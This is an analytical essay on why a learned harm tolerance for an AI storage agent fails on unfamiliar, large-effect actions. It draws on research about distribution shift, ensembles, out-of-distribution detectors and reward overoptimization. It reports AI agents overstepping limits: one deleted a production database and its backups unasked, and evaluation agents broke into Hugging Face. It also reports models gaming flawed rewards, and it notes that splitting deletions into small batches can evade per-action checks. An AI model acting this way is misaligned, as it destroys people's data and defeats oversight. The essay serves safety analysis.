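(1/N) · [L(c, y₁) + … + L(c, y_N)]

With mean squared error, c is the average label, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the set of label frequencies. A network trained with cross-entropy on equal numbers of pictures from ten classes would therefore drift towards giving each class a probability of 10%.

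The experiments covered eight datasets and three loss functions: cross-entropy, mean squared error and a Gaussian loss for predicting a number together with its uncertainty. Some tests added noise or blur to images, and others used natural differences, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. The researchers scored the unfamiliarity of the test inputs by how well a simple classifier could learn to distinguish them from the training inputs. Predictions generally moved closer to the constant as this score rose.

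The pattern held for both images and text, but the evidence for text is more limited. It came from one set of Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only misclassified reviews to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident about the cases they get wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to the few directions in which the training features vary. Features from an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinking in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. When they set the features entering the later layers to zero, the output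 was close to the optimal constant.

The same paper describes two exceptions. When the researchers altered digits to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs brought its estimates closer to the constant, but speckling them with impulse noise raised the estimates. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The second case is more worrying for a learned tolerance because no one was trying to fool the network, and the unfamiliar input just had more of a feature that the network already used.

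A very large file count may be an exception of that kind. The finding concerns inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and the mathematical analysis limits how large an input can be. If a network receives the raw file count as one of its inputs, two million is far outside the range it was trained on. Many networks are piecewise linear, so when one input keeps growing, the output eventually follows a straight line. The refusal probability then usually approaches 0% or 100%, depending on the line's direction, and doesn't return to the average.

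If the pattern holds for the storage agent, it will probably fall back on allowing the deletion. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' result, since they did not test permissions. The reviewers allowed 97% of the deletions, so the best constant guess under cross-entropy is a 97% probability of approval. That looks like confidence, even though the agent is only falling back on the average. In a balanced ten-class problem, the same fallback would give each class a probability of 10%, which at least looks like uncertainty.

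The paper's theory gives one reason to doubt the exact figure of 97%. In a simplified network, the final bias depends only on the training cases closest to the boundary between the two labels, so it matches the overall average only if those cases have the same mix of labels as the full training set. Borderline deletions probably include more than 3% refusals, which would put the fallback below 97%, though nobody seems to have a good reason to expect it to fall as far as 50%.

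### Making caution the default

Since the constant depends on the loss function, a designer can choose a loss that makes the constant a cautious output. Kang and colleagues tried this by training networks to predict the reward for each answer and for abstaining. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten classes, a random guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on these averages will abstain.

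On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained and received much less reward on unfamiliar images, although the two approaches performed about equally on familiar ones. This comparison somewhat favours the reward-predicting networks, because abstaining is never the right answer in an ordinary classifier's training. However, they also came fairly close to the performance of an idealised classifier that abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves, and they did so without such calibration.

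The same penalty would not work for the storage agent. Suppose a harmless deletion earns +1, abstaining earns 0, and a harmful deletion costs c, where every refused deletion counts as harmful. The average reward for allowing a deletion is

0.97 · 1 − 0.03 · c

With c at 4, the average is 0.85, so the default is still to allow. The average becomes negative only when c exceeds 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Even at 33, it is −0.02, and a network that had drifted only partway towards that value could easily still allow deletion. The required penalty also rises as harmful proposals become rarer. If reviewers had refused only two of the 2,000 deletions, c would have to exceed 999.

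A penalty of 33 also changes what the agent does in familiar cases. Allowing a deletion is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1/34, or 2.9%. On the logarithmic curve, the refusal probability reaches that level at about 100 files, so the agent would abstain from every larger deletion, although the reviewers allowed at least 95% of them. This follows from the remedy, because if a deletion of average risk is not worth allowing, no riskier deletion is either.

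Better features would let the agent abstain less often. If it could tell contracts from old log files, most deletions might have a risk far below 2.9%. The agent could also abstain by asking a reviewer, which would take staff time. Without better features, the company has to choose between a permissive default for strange cases and frequent interruptions in ordinary ones.

### Language models have a different default

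Language models already have knowledge from a large body of text before they are fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task, and this changes the fallback. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning.

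In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the target answers for familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those for unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. After fine-tuning, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached an even split between B and C. The average over all the training answers would have given A and D some probability too. According to the researchers, the model can connect familiar questions to their answers using what it already knows, but it can reduce its training loss on unfamiliar questions only by learning which answers are common among them.

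A second experiment used trivia questions. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often the less familiar a new question was. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were spread across questions regardless of familiarity, its answers did not vary with familiarity. The model's behavior therefore depended on which questions had the cautious labels as well as on how many did.

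The effect also appeared in reward models, which score a response and so resemble a learned severity score. A standard reward model, trained on answers from GPT-3.5, greatly overrated unfamiliar answers written by Llama 2. A second reward model, trained on Llama 2's own answers, learned to score unfamiliar answers low, because most of Llama 2's answers on topics it didn't know were false and earned low rewards. When each reward model was used to train a language model to write short biographies, 53% of the claims were true with the standard reward model and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the shares were 54% and 80%.

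For a language model judging deletions, this suggests that the strangest of the 2,000 cases matter more than the 97% average. If 100 of them involved files unlike anything the model knew, and reviewers refused 40 of those, the fallback would be a refusal probability of about 40%. Under the reward scheme above, a penalty of just over 1.5 would then make abstaining the default. If the reviewers had approved all 100, the fallback would be more permissive than the overall average. These numbers are invented. The experiments tested one model on questions of fact, so they are indirect evidence about permissions.

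In these experiments, a question was unfamiliar because the model lacked the knowledge to answer it, but a large action may not be unfamiliar in this way. A command to delete a whole directory reads the same whether the directory contains 1,000 files or two million, and both may be familiar to a language model. If so, the fallback would not occur, and the model would judge the larger deletion as it judges the smaller one.

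### The Challenger launch

NASA faced this kind of extrapolation on the night of January 27, 1986, when it had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning at a forecast temperature of 31°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rocket motors, worried that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. The 23 earlier flights with usable records had launched at temperatures between 53°F and 81°F, so the forecast was 22 degrees below a range only 28 degrees wide.

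Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the debate over whether to launch, written by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who analysed the data in 1989. The engineers and managers looked at a plot of the seven flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. These included both cold and warm flights, so the group concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect. The plot left out the 16 flights without damage because people thought they were uninformative. All 16 had launched at 66°F or above, while all four flights below 65°F had damage. Thiokol recommended launching on schedule, and a leak through one of the joints destroyed the shuttle.

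Using all the flights would have revealed the danger, but it would not have settled the probability of damage at 31°F. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, fits a logistic curve to data on those flights' 138 O-rings, nine of which were damaged. He then refits it without a flight at 75°F whose damage was of a different kind, and again without two flights at 70°F. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* repeats the first fit on another published version of the data, which may count damage slightly differently. The table gives the chance of damage to each O-ring under these fits and under two simpler models calculated from Simonoff's data.

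| Model | At 53°F | At 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all 23 flights | 26% | 82% |
| Logistic, without the 75°F flight | 33% | 96% |
| Logistic, also without two 70°F flights | 39% | 99.7% |
| Logistic, other version of the data | 55% | 99% |
| Decision tree with one group below 65°F | 21% | 21% |
| Average of all flights | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The logistic estimates at 31°F are all high enough that any of them should have stopped the launch, but they are much less certain than they look. Simonoff's figures for the first fit imply a 95% interval of about 16% to 99% at 31°F, compared with 2% to 10% at 70°F, where there were many flights. The interval at 31°F also assumes that the logistic curve is correct. The tree and the average show what other models would have predicted, and a neural network's prediction would move towards the average if it followed the pattern described above.

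After the accident, a committee reviewing the shuttle programme's risk procedures tried to calculate the probability of losing the shuttle. In *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, from the National Academies Press, it first estimated a 95% chance that hot gas would erode a given primary O-ring at 31°F, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%, and warned that the extrapolation added considerable uncertainty. It then multiplied this by 29% for the chance that gas would blow past an eroded ring, and by another 29% for the chance that the gas would then erode the secondary ring behind it. The product is about 8% per joint.

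The last step required the probability that an eroded secondary ring would fail. No secondary ring had ever failed in flight, so the committee could not estimate this probability from the flight record, just as the penalty for permanent deletion can't be estimated from verdicts on backed-up files. If the probability was 25%, the committee's 90% interval for the chance that at least one of the six joints would fail ran from 1% to 12%. Engineers could argue about the 25% using tests and physical reasoning.

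Later statisticians drew the same distinction between uncertainty inside and outside the range of the data. *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks* (Fygenson, 2008) argues that data cannot resolve uncertainty about the model beyond their range, and proposes choosing models that match how pessimistic or optimistic the decision maker wants to be. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls logistic and related models inherently deficient for such forecasts and explicitly adds expert judgment. I find these arguments persuasive for the storage agent too, because the company already knows that losing every file could ruin it, and a curve fitted to routine verdicts cannot reflect that knowledge.

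Some participants in the debate before the launch proposed waiting until the temperature rose above 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. This required no estimate of what would happen at 31°F. Similarly, the storage agent could stop and ask before deleting more than 1,000 files or any file without a backup.

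## Would anyone notice that the tolerance had failed?

A rule that makes the agent stop and ask would matter less if the company could reliably notice a wrong verdict in time. The company could notice one when it tests the agent, when the agent decides on a particular deletion, or when the consequences appear. A failure can go unnoticed at one of these points and be obvious at another.

### Testing before use

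The usual test is to set aside some of the verdicts, fit the tolerance to the rest, and count how often its predictions match the ones set aside. If the company sets aside 400 of its 2,000 verdicts at random, about 12 will be refusals, so a rule that approves everything scores about 97%. Since none of the verdicts concerns a very large or permanent deletion, the tolerance's score would be the same even if it were completely wrong about such deletions.

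Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how far such scores can mislead. They worked with reward models that choose the better of two replies to a prompt. A small language model learned from correct labels, then labelled new pairs of replies to train a larger model. The small model represents overseers who know less than the system they supervise. The researchers used six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one at a time, then tested the result on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two in the same category.

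In one case, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned from HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. It picked the preferred reply in 75.7% of the held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, only 3.6 points below the same model trained on correct labels. On Anthropic Helpful, another helpfulness dataset, it scored 54.4%, where guessing would score 50%.

The averages are less dramatic. The students scored below a large model trained on correct labels for the test dataset, by 1.0 point on familiar datasets and 6.4 points on unfamiliar ones. When the large model learned from correct labels instead, 5.2 of the 6.4 points remained, so better labels from more careful reviewers would have closed only a small part of that gap.

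A model with a higher held-out score can even do worse on unfamiliar data. When Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 by four methods, the methods' ranking on Anthropic Helpful was the exact reverse of their ranking on HelpSteer3. The method that scored lowest on HelpSteer3, at 64.2%, scored highest on Anthropic Helpful, at 67.6%. This was an extreme case. Among the Llama models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, the method the researchers propose came first on all three helpfulness datasets. It keeps the model's internal representations close to those it had before training on preferences, and it cut the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5.

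These results are only indirect evidence about side effects, because the models judged chat replies and nobody varied how much harm a reply could do. The datasets also differ in several ways. HelpSteer3 prompts are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and different people labelled the replies by different standards, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect disagreement about what makes a reply good.

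The company could run a similar test by fitting the tolerance to deletions of up to 100 files and checking it on deletions of 100 to 1,000. This would show whether the tolerance carries over to deletions up to ten times larger. But the verdicts include no deletions of two million files and none without a backup, so splitting them differently can't test the tolerance on those cases.

### Confidence and disagreement

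Suppose the deployed agent proposes deleting the two million files. The company could have a reviewer check any deletion that the agent gives less than a 90% chance of approval. The logarithmic curve from the previous section gives 76%, which would trigger a review. The decision tree gives 95% and a network that reverts to the average gives about 97%, so with either model, the deletion would go through without review.

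Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unlike the training data. A classifier's confidence depends on how clearly one of the known labels beats the others. A model trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Confidence can also be low in ordinary cases. If the reviewers are evenly split over deleting old contracts, an alarm triggered by low confidence will go off for deleting 40 contracts but may not for deleting two million log files.

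A more promising signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained to do the same job. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common version, in which K small networks score the same response and the standard deviation of their scores serves as the uncertainty:

u = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1) )

Here r₁ to r_K are the individual scores and r̄ is their mean. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) also uses the largest difference between any two members' scores and recommends discarding or penalising scores when the members disagree strongly.

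This could work well for the size of a deletion. The curves and the decision tree from the previous section nearly agree about routine deletions, but their refusal probabilities for deleting the two million files range from about 5% to 100%, so an ensemble containing all of them would clearly flag that deletion. An ensemble of five logarithmic curves, each fitted to a different random sample of the verdicts, would disagree much less because every curve would extrapolate in the same way.

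Whether the members disagree about permanent deletions depends on how training treats w₂, the weight on files with no remaining copy, which routine verdicts can't determine. If each member starts with a small random w₂ and keeps it, two members with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would differ by 40,000 penalty points over two million files. But if training shrinks w₂ to zero, all the members will add no penalty for permanence. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each network's weights towards their own random starting values to preserve diversity among the members. This can only help if the members receive information about backups.

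The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement within an ensemble predicts error in practice. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement predicted errors moderately well on synthetic data, and better in larger ensembles. With real human judgments, they used disagreement to choose which examples people should label next and found no significant improvement.

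### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles have a more basic weakness, which a little algebra makes clear. Write each member's score for an action as

score = s + c + u

where s is the true severity, c is an error that all members share, and u is the member's own error. Disagreement is the spread of the scores around their average. Since s and c are the same for every member, they cancel when the average is subtracted, and only the differences in u are left. If five members all score a deletion at about 2, the true severity could be 2 or it could be 1,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general result: without outside evidence or further assumptions, no calculation on the members' scores can identify a shared error. Averaging doesn't remove it either. With J members whose own errors are independent, the variance of the average error is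 Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and adding members reduces only the second term.

The storage agent's errors are likely to be shared, because every member learns from the same 2,000 verdicts and lacks the same information.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal tested whether training language models against ensembles of reward models would stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they worked best when their members had been through separate pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern on school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but during long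 training the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell.

Later work puts numbers on how much the members have in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

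9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of those the answer was wrong. That is an error rate of 9%, compared with about 0.01% for unanimous answers from independent judges of the same quality. The 9% figure may overstate the problem, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and some of the "wrong" answers were probably defensible.

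Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

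*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is the closest study to a test of how models judge the size of an effect. It gave 15 openly available models 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came at roughly two million, so this tendency alone would not make the models underestimate any deletion in the storage example, though it might make them underestimate larger effects. The tendency also accounted for only a minor part of the error that a model's repeated answers shared. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had shared no error.

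Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had barely changed. A company that had its models discuss a deletion before voting could therefore still get the wrong verdict, without the disagreement that might have alerted it to the problem. The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

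Ensembles still help against errors their members don't share. In a test by Afrin and Shihab on mathematics problems, five judges together selected correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overrated the selected answers less. But agreement among the members of an ensemble is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be.

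### Unusual inputs and unusual effects

A company could also use an out-of-distribution detector, which is built to recognise unfamiliar cases. One common type compares a model's internal features for a new input with its features for the training data, and raises an alarm if they are far apart.

Li and colleagues tested such a detector by showing dogs to a model trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. The usual measure of success is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen new case as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. For dogs it was 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training had never required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were nearly the same. Training on the company's verdicts has likewise never required a model to distinguish a deletion with a backup from one without.

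A dog looks different from a cat, even if this particular model ignores the difference, but the text of a computer command may barely show how large its effect will be. Suppose the folder /archive/2019/tmp contains two files and /archive contains two million. The command to delete /archive is a few characters shorter than the command to delete /archive/2019/tmp, but it deletes a million times as many files. Both commands and their paths are ordinary, so a detector that reads only the text has no basis for flagging the larger deletion as more unusual. It may well raise an alarm over a harmless file with a peculiar name.

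An ordinary input can have an unusual effect, but most detectors check only for unusual inputs. For example, the same command removes a spare copy on Monday and the last copy on Tuesday if someone has deleted the backups overnight. A detector that receives only the command must give it the same score on both days.

A detector can work, however, if its inputs describe the effect. Before each deletion, the storage agent could do a dry run that lists the files the command would remove and checks how many have another copy. The company could then compare these two numbers with the ranges in its 2,000 verdicts. Both numbers would fall outside those ranges, so even a very simple check would raise an alarm. Three conditions have to hold:

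- The agent can work out the effect before acting. This is easy for deletions but hard for an email or a price change, whose effects depend on how other people respond.
- Someone has chosen the right quantities to measure. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the features that best separated new images from familiar ones improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of new image made the detector worse at finding others.
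- The detector receives the raw quantities, not a capped deviation measure.

The check also has to add up effects over time. The agent could delete all two million files in 2,000 batches of 1,000, with no batch exceeding the familiar range.

Detectors less accurate than this also have a practical problem, because severe cases are rare. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 would be a disaster, and a detector catches 90% of disasters but also flags 5% of harmless deletions. Reviewers would then get about 555 false alarms for every real one. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one without looking closely.

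### After the deletion

If neither the tests nor the agent's own signals give a warning, the company may still find out from the results. Whether it finds out soon enough depends on whether the situation is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls "low-stakes" in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. This means that people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Distribution shift is not a serious worry in such a situation. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but people can keep retraining it on the new cases, and its mistakes in the meantime do little total harm.

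Christiano makes this precise with two quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before its training catches up. After T decisions, the aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to be at most on the order of

ρ · k · √T

This bound grows with the square root of T, so four times as many decisions only double it, and the average loss per decision keeps falling. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. For simple learning problems, in which the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), the bound follows from a known theorem. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't claim a proof.

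The storage agent's original job fits this description. Suppose restoring a wrongly deleted batch costs at most $10 of staff time, the agent makes 1,000 deletions a day, and the company retrains it every night. The company can then lose at most $10,000 before retraining. When the agent gains the power to delete two million files and their backups, ρ becomes the value of those files. If losing them would bankrupt the company, even retraining after every deletion wouldn't help, because there would be no later decisions over which the average could recover.

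Whether a failure is low-stakes depends partly on who bears the loss. A vendor that supplies the agent to 10,000 companies could learn from one customer's ruin and retrain the agent for the other 9,999. The stakes may be fairly low for the vendor, but the ruined customer gets nothing from the improvement.

A backup makes a decision low-stakes only if someone notices the mistake while the backup still exists. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and an employee looks for a missing file after 60, a deletion that seemed routine has become permanent. The delay k must therefore include the time to discover an error as well as the time to retrain. Christiano's mathematical argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, and he acknowledges that real feedback may take years. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster if people don't understand them,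 because things can get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces".

For the storage agent, the possible failures compare as follows.

| Failure | In testing | At the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless routine deletions | Visible | Visible in the number of refusals | Visible as storage fills up |
| Approving a harmful routine deletion | Visible if reviewers judged similar cases | Sometimes visible as low confidence | Visible, usually in time to restore the files |
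| Deleting two million files and their backups | Silent | Silent unless the agent counts files and copies first | Visible, but too late |
| Deleting the same files and backups in 2,000 batches | Silent | Silent unless the agent checks for copies or keeps a running total | Visible, perhaps partway through |
| Deleting the only recording of an earthquake | Silent | Silent unless the agent checks for copies | Silent |

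Deleting the earthquake recording is the mistake the agent is least likely to learn from, though not necessarily the one that most harms the company. Nobody had ever opened the file, so nobody will report it missing. When the company next retrains the agent, the data will include this as another deletion that caused no complaints.

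## Do more capable agents make the failure more likely?

Suppose the company replaces the model behind its storage agent with a more capable one but keeps the tolerance learned from the 2,000 verdicts. The new agent has greater reach, so it will do more things that no reviewer judged. It also compares more plans before it acts, so it is more likely to find a harmful plan that the tolerance allows. This effect is called selection. But the new agent may also understand better what its actions will do and what the company would want.

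### Actions nobody has judged

One common measure of an agent's reach is the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, times how long human programmers take to complete a set of software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026, the newsletter Faster, Please! reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

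Longer tasks contain more actions. If one action in 1,000 is unlike anything the reviewers judged, a task of ten actions has about a 1% chance of including such an action, and a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance.

Critics think the METR figures exaggerate what agents can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks are all in software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than the METR figures imply. These objections are good reasons to doubt that an agent will finish a long job, but they are less reassuring about side effects, since an agent that fails at its task can still do damage while trying.

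Access can matter more than task length. In 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a live database within seconds, along with its backups, which were on the same storage volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a test environment and trying to get past a problem with its credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The most recent restore point was months old, and the company could not recover all of its data. The incident closely resembles the storage example, but the details come mostly from the company's founder and don't show how the agent had learned which actions were acceptable.

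More capable agents also find new methods. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that no human operator had ordered the attack and that the agents were trying to succeed at their tasks. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. A cybersecurity evaluation encourages agents to look for weaknesses, so the break-in is weak evidence about how often agents would do this in office work.

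### Searching for a plan that passes

Selection can cause trouble even if the agent's access stays the same. Suppose the agent needs to free some space and comes up with several harmful ways to do it. The tolerance has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each one. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful plans passes is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for 10 plans and 87% for 100. The table compares this with two cases in which the errors are not independent. In the middle column, the tolerance is badly wrong about one situation in ten, where it passes each harmful plan with a probability of 20%, and it makes no mistakes elsewhere. In the last column, it passes either all the harmful plans in a situation or none of them.

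| Harmful plans considered | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 2% |

Shared errors therefore limit how much a longer search adds to the risk, but they give no protection where the tolerance is wrong. If w₂, the penalty for losing last copies, is zero, every plan that deletes last copies avoids it, so the agent doesn't need to search. The risk can also be higher than it would be with independent errors. If exactly one harmful plan in 50 always passes, an agent that tries all 50 is certain to find it.

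The calculation also assumes that the agent's plans are no more likely to be approved than randomly chosen ones, but an agent that learns from experience can do better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model in training detected the pattern and exploited it until training collapsed. If the storage agent similarly learned what kind of plan gets approved, the pass rate among its harmful plans might rise from 2% to 20%. The chance that at least one of ten harmful plans is approved would then be 89%, assuming independent errors.

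A harmful plan that the tolerance allows does damage only if the agent prefers it to the harmless plans, which it often will. For example, an agent rewarded for free space would delete two million files as soon as the tolerance allowed it, because that frees far more space than any routine deletion.

### What earlier experiments found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of its comparisons. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. The researchers found that this formula fitted well:

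true score = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original answers and the selected ones. The constants α and β describe how quickly selection helps at first and how quickly the benefit wears off. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000.

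Random errors in the small model's scores can't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of the true scores, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any apparent improvement is real, and more searching still helps on average. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers outside the range of the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The storage agent's logarithmic curve fails in much the same way. The company can't expect extreme cases to be rare with a capable agent, because the agent's search leads to them.

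In this study, larger reward models were more robust to selection. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. The true score peaked at almost the same d for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested. The researchers also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could.

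In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agents' abilities more widely. They gave agents nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game, and changed the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly.

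In one experiment, agents controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the agents for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, slowing the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stuck. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

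The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a good match on ordinary behaviour did not guarantee against failure. But in four of the nine cases, greater capability did not lower the true reward, and one of the five failures is debatable. The larger diabetes agents reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues count the result as a failure because the treatment cost more.

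### How much search a set of verdicts can support

More recent work asks how the number of judgments limits useful search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model, the average gain from selection is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the options' true values, K is the search effort measured as a divergence, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all options that are relevant to the case at hand. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more search can't raise this limit.

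If p is 1, the logarithm equals 8.3 for 2,000 judgments and 15.2 for two million, so a thousand times as many judgments raise the limit on the gain by only 35%. Since K also grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, an agent that compares ten times as many plans needs at least about ten times as many judgments to make the extra search worthwhile.

The researchers tested the prediction with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest models, the best achievable gain followed the square root of the logarithm almost exactly, but the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. A large reward model supplied all the judgments, so nobody has yet confirmed the result with human judgments.

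The formula puts an upper limit on the benefit of search, but not on the harm. In the theory, an option nobody has judged has average expected value, but the storage agent's unjudged options include deleting everything.

Catastrophe is the subject of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026). Their agent scores outcomes by an imperfect measure and is capable enough to find the plan with the highest expected score. They prove that under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the measure contains at least this much information about what people want:

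bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D depends on the gap between an acceptable result and the result of pursuing an unrelated goal. If these are worth 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer has to supply about four million bits, whereas 2,000 yes-or-no verdicts supply at most 2,000. (These values are only an illustration.)

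Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages few. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. A very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages until a disastrous blackout. The researchers also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than an uninformed one.

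Their theorem makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. We could then infer nothing about deleting 41 contracts from an agent's refusal to delete 40. An extended version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but one group's value still gives no information about another's. The theorem also concerns agents that score outcomes, so it applies less directly to a tolerance that approves or refuses individual actions. It is a good reason to worry about selection, but we can't use it to predict how a real storage agent would behave.

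*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less. The company would still have to catch the harmful plan before the agent carried it out.

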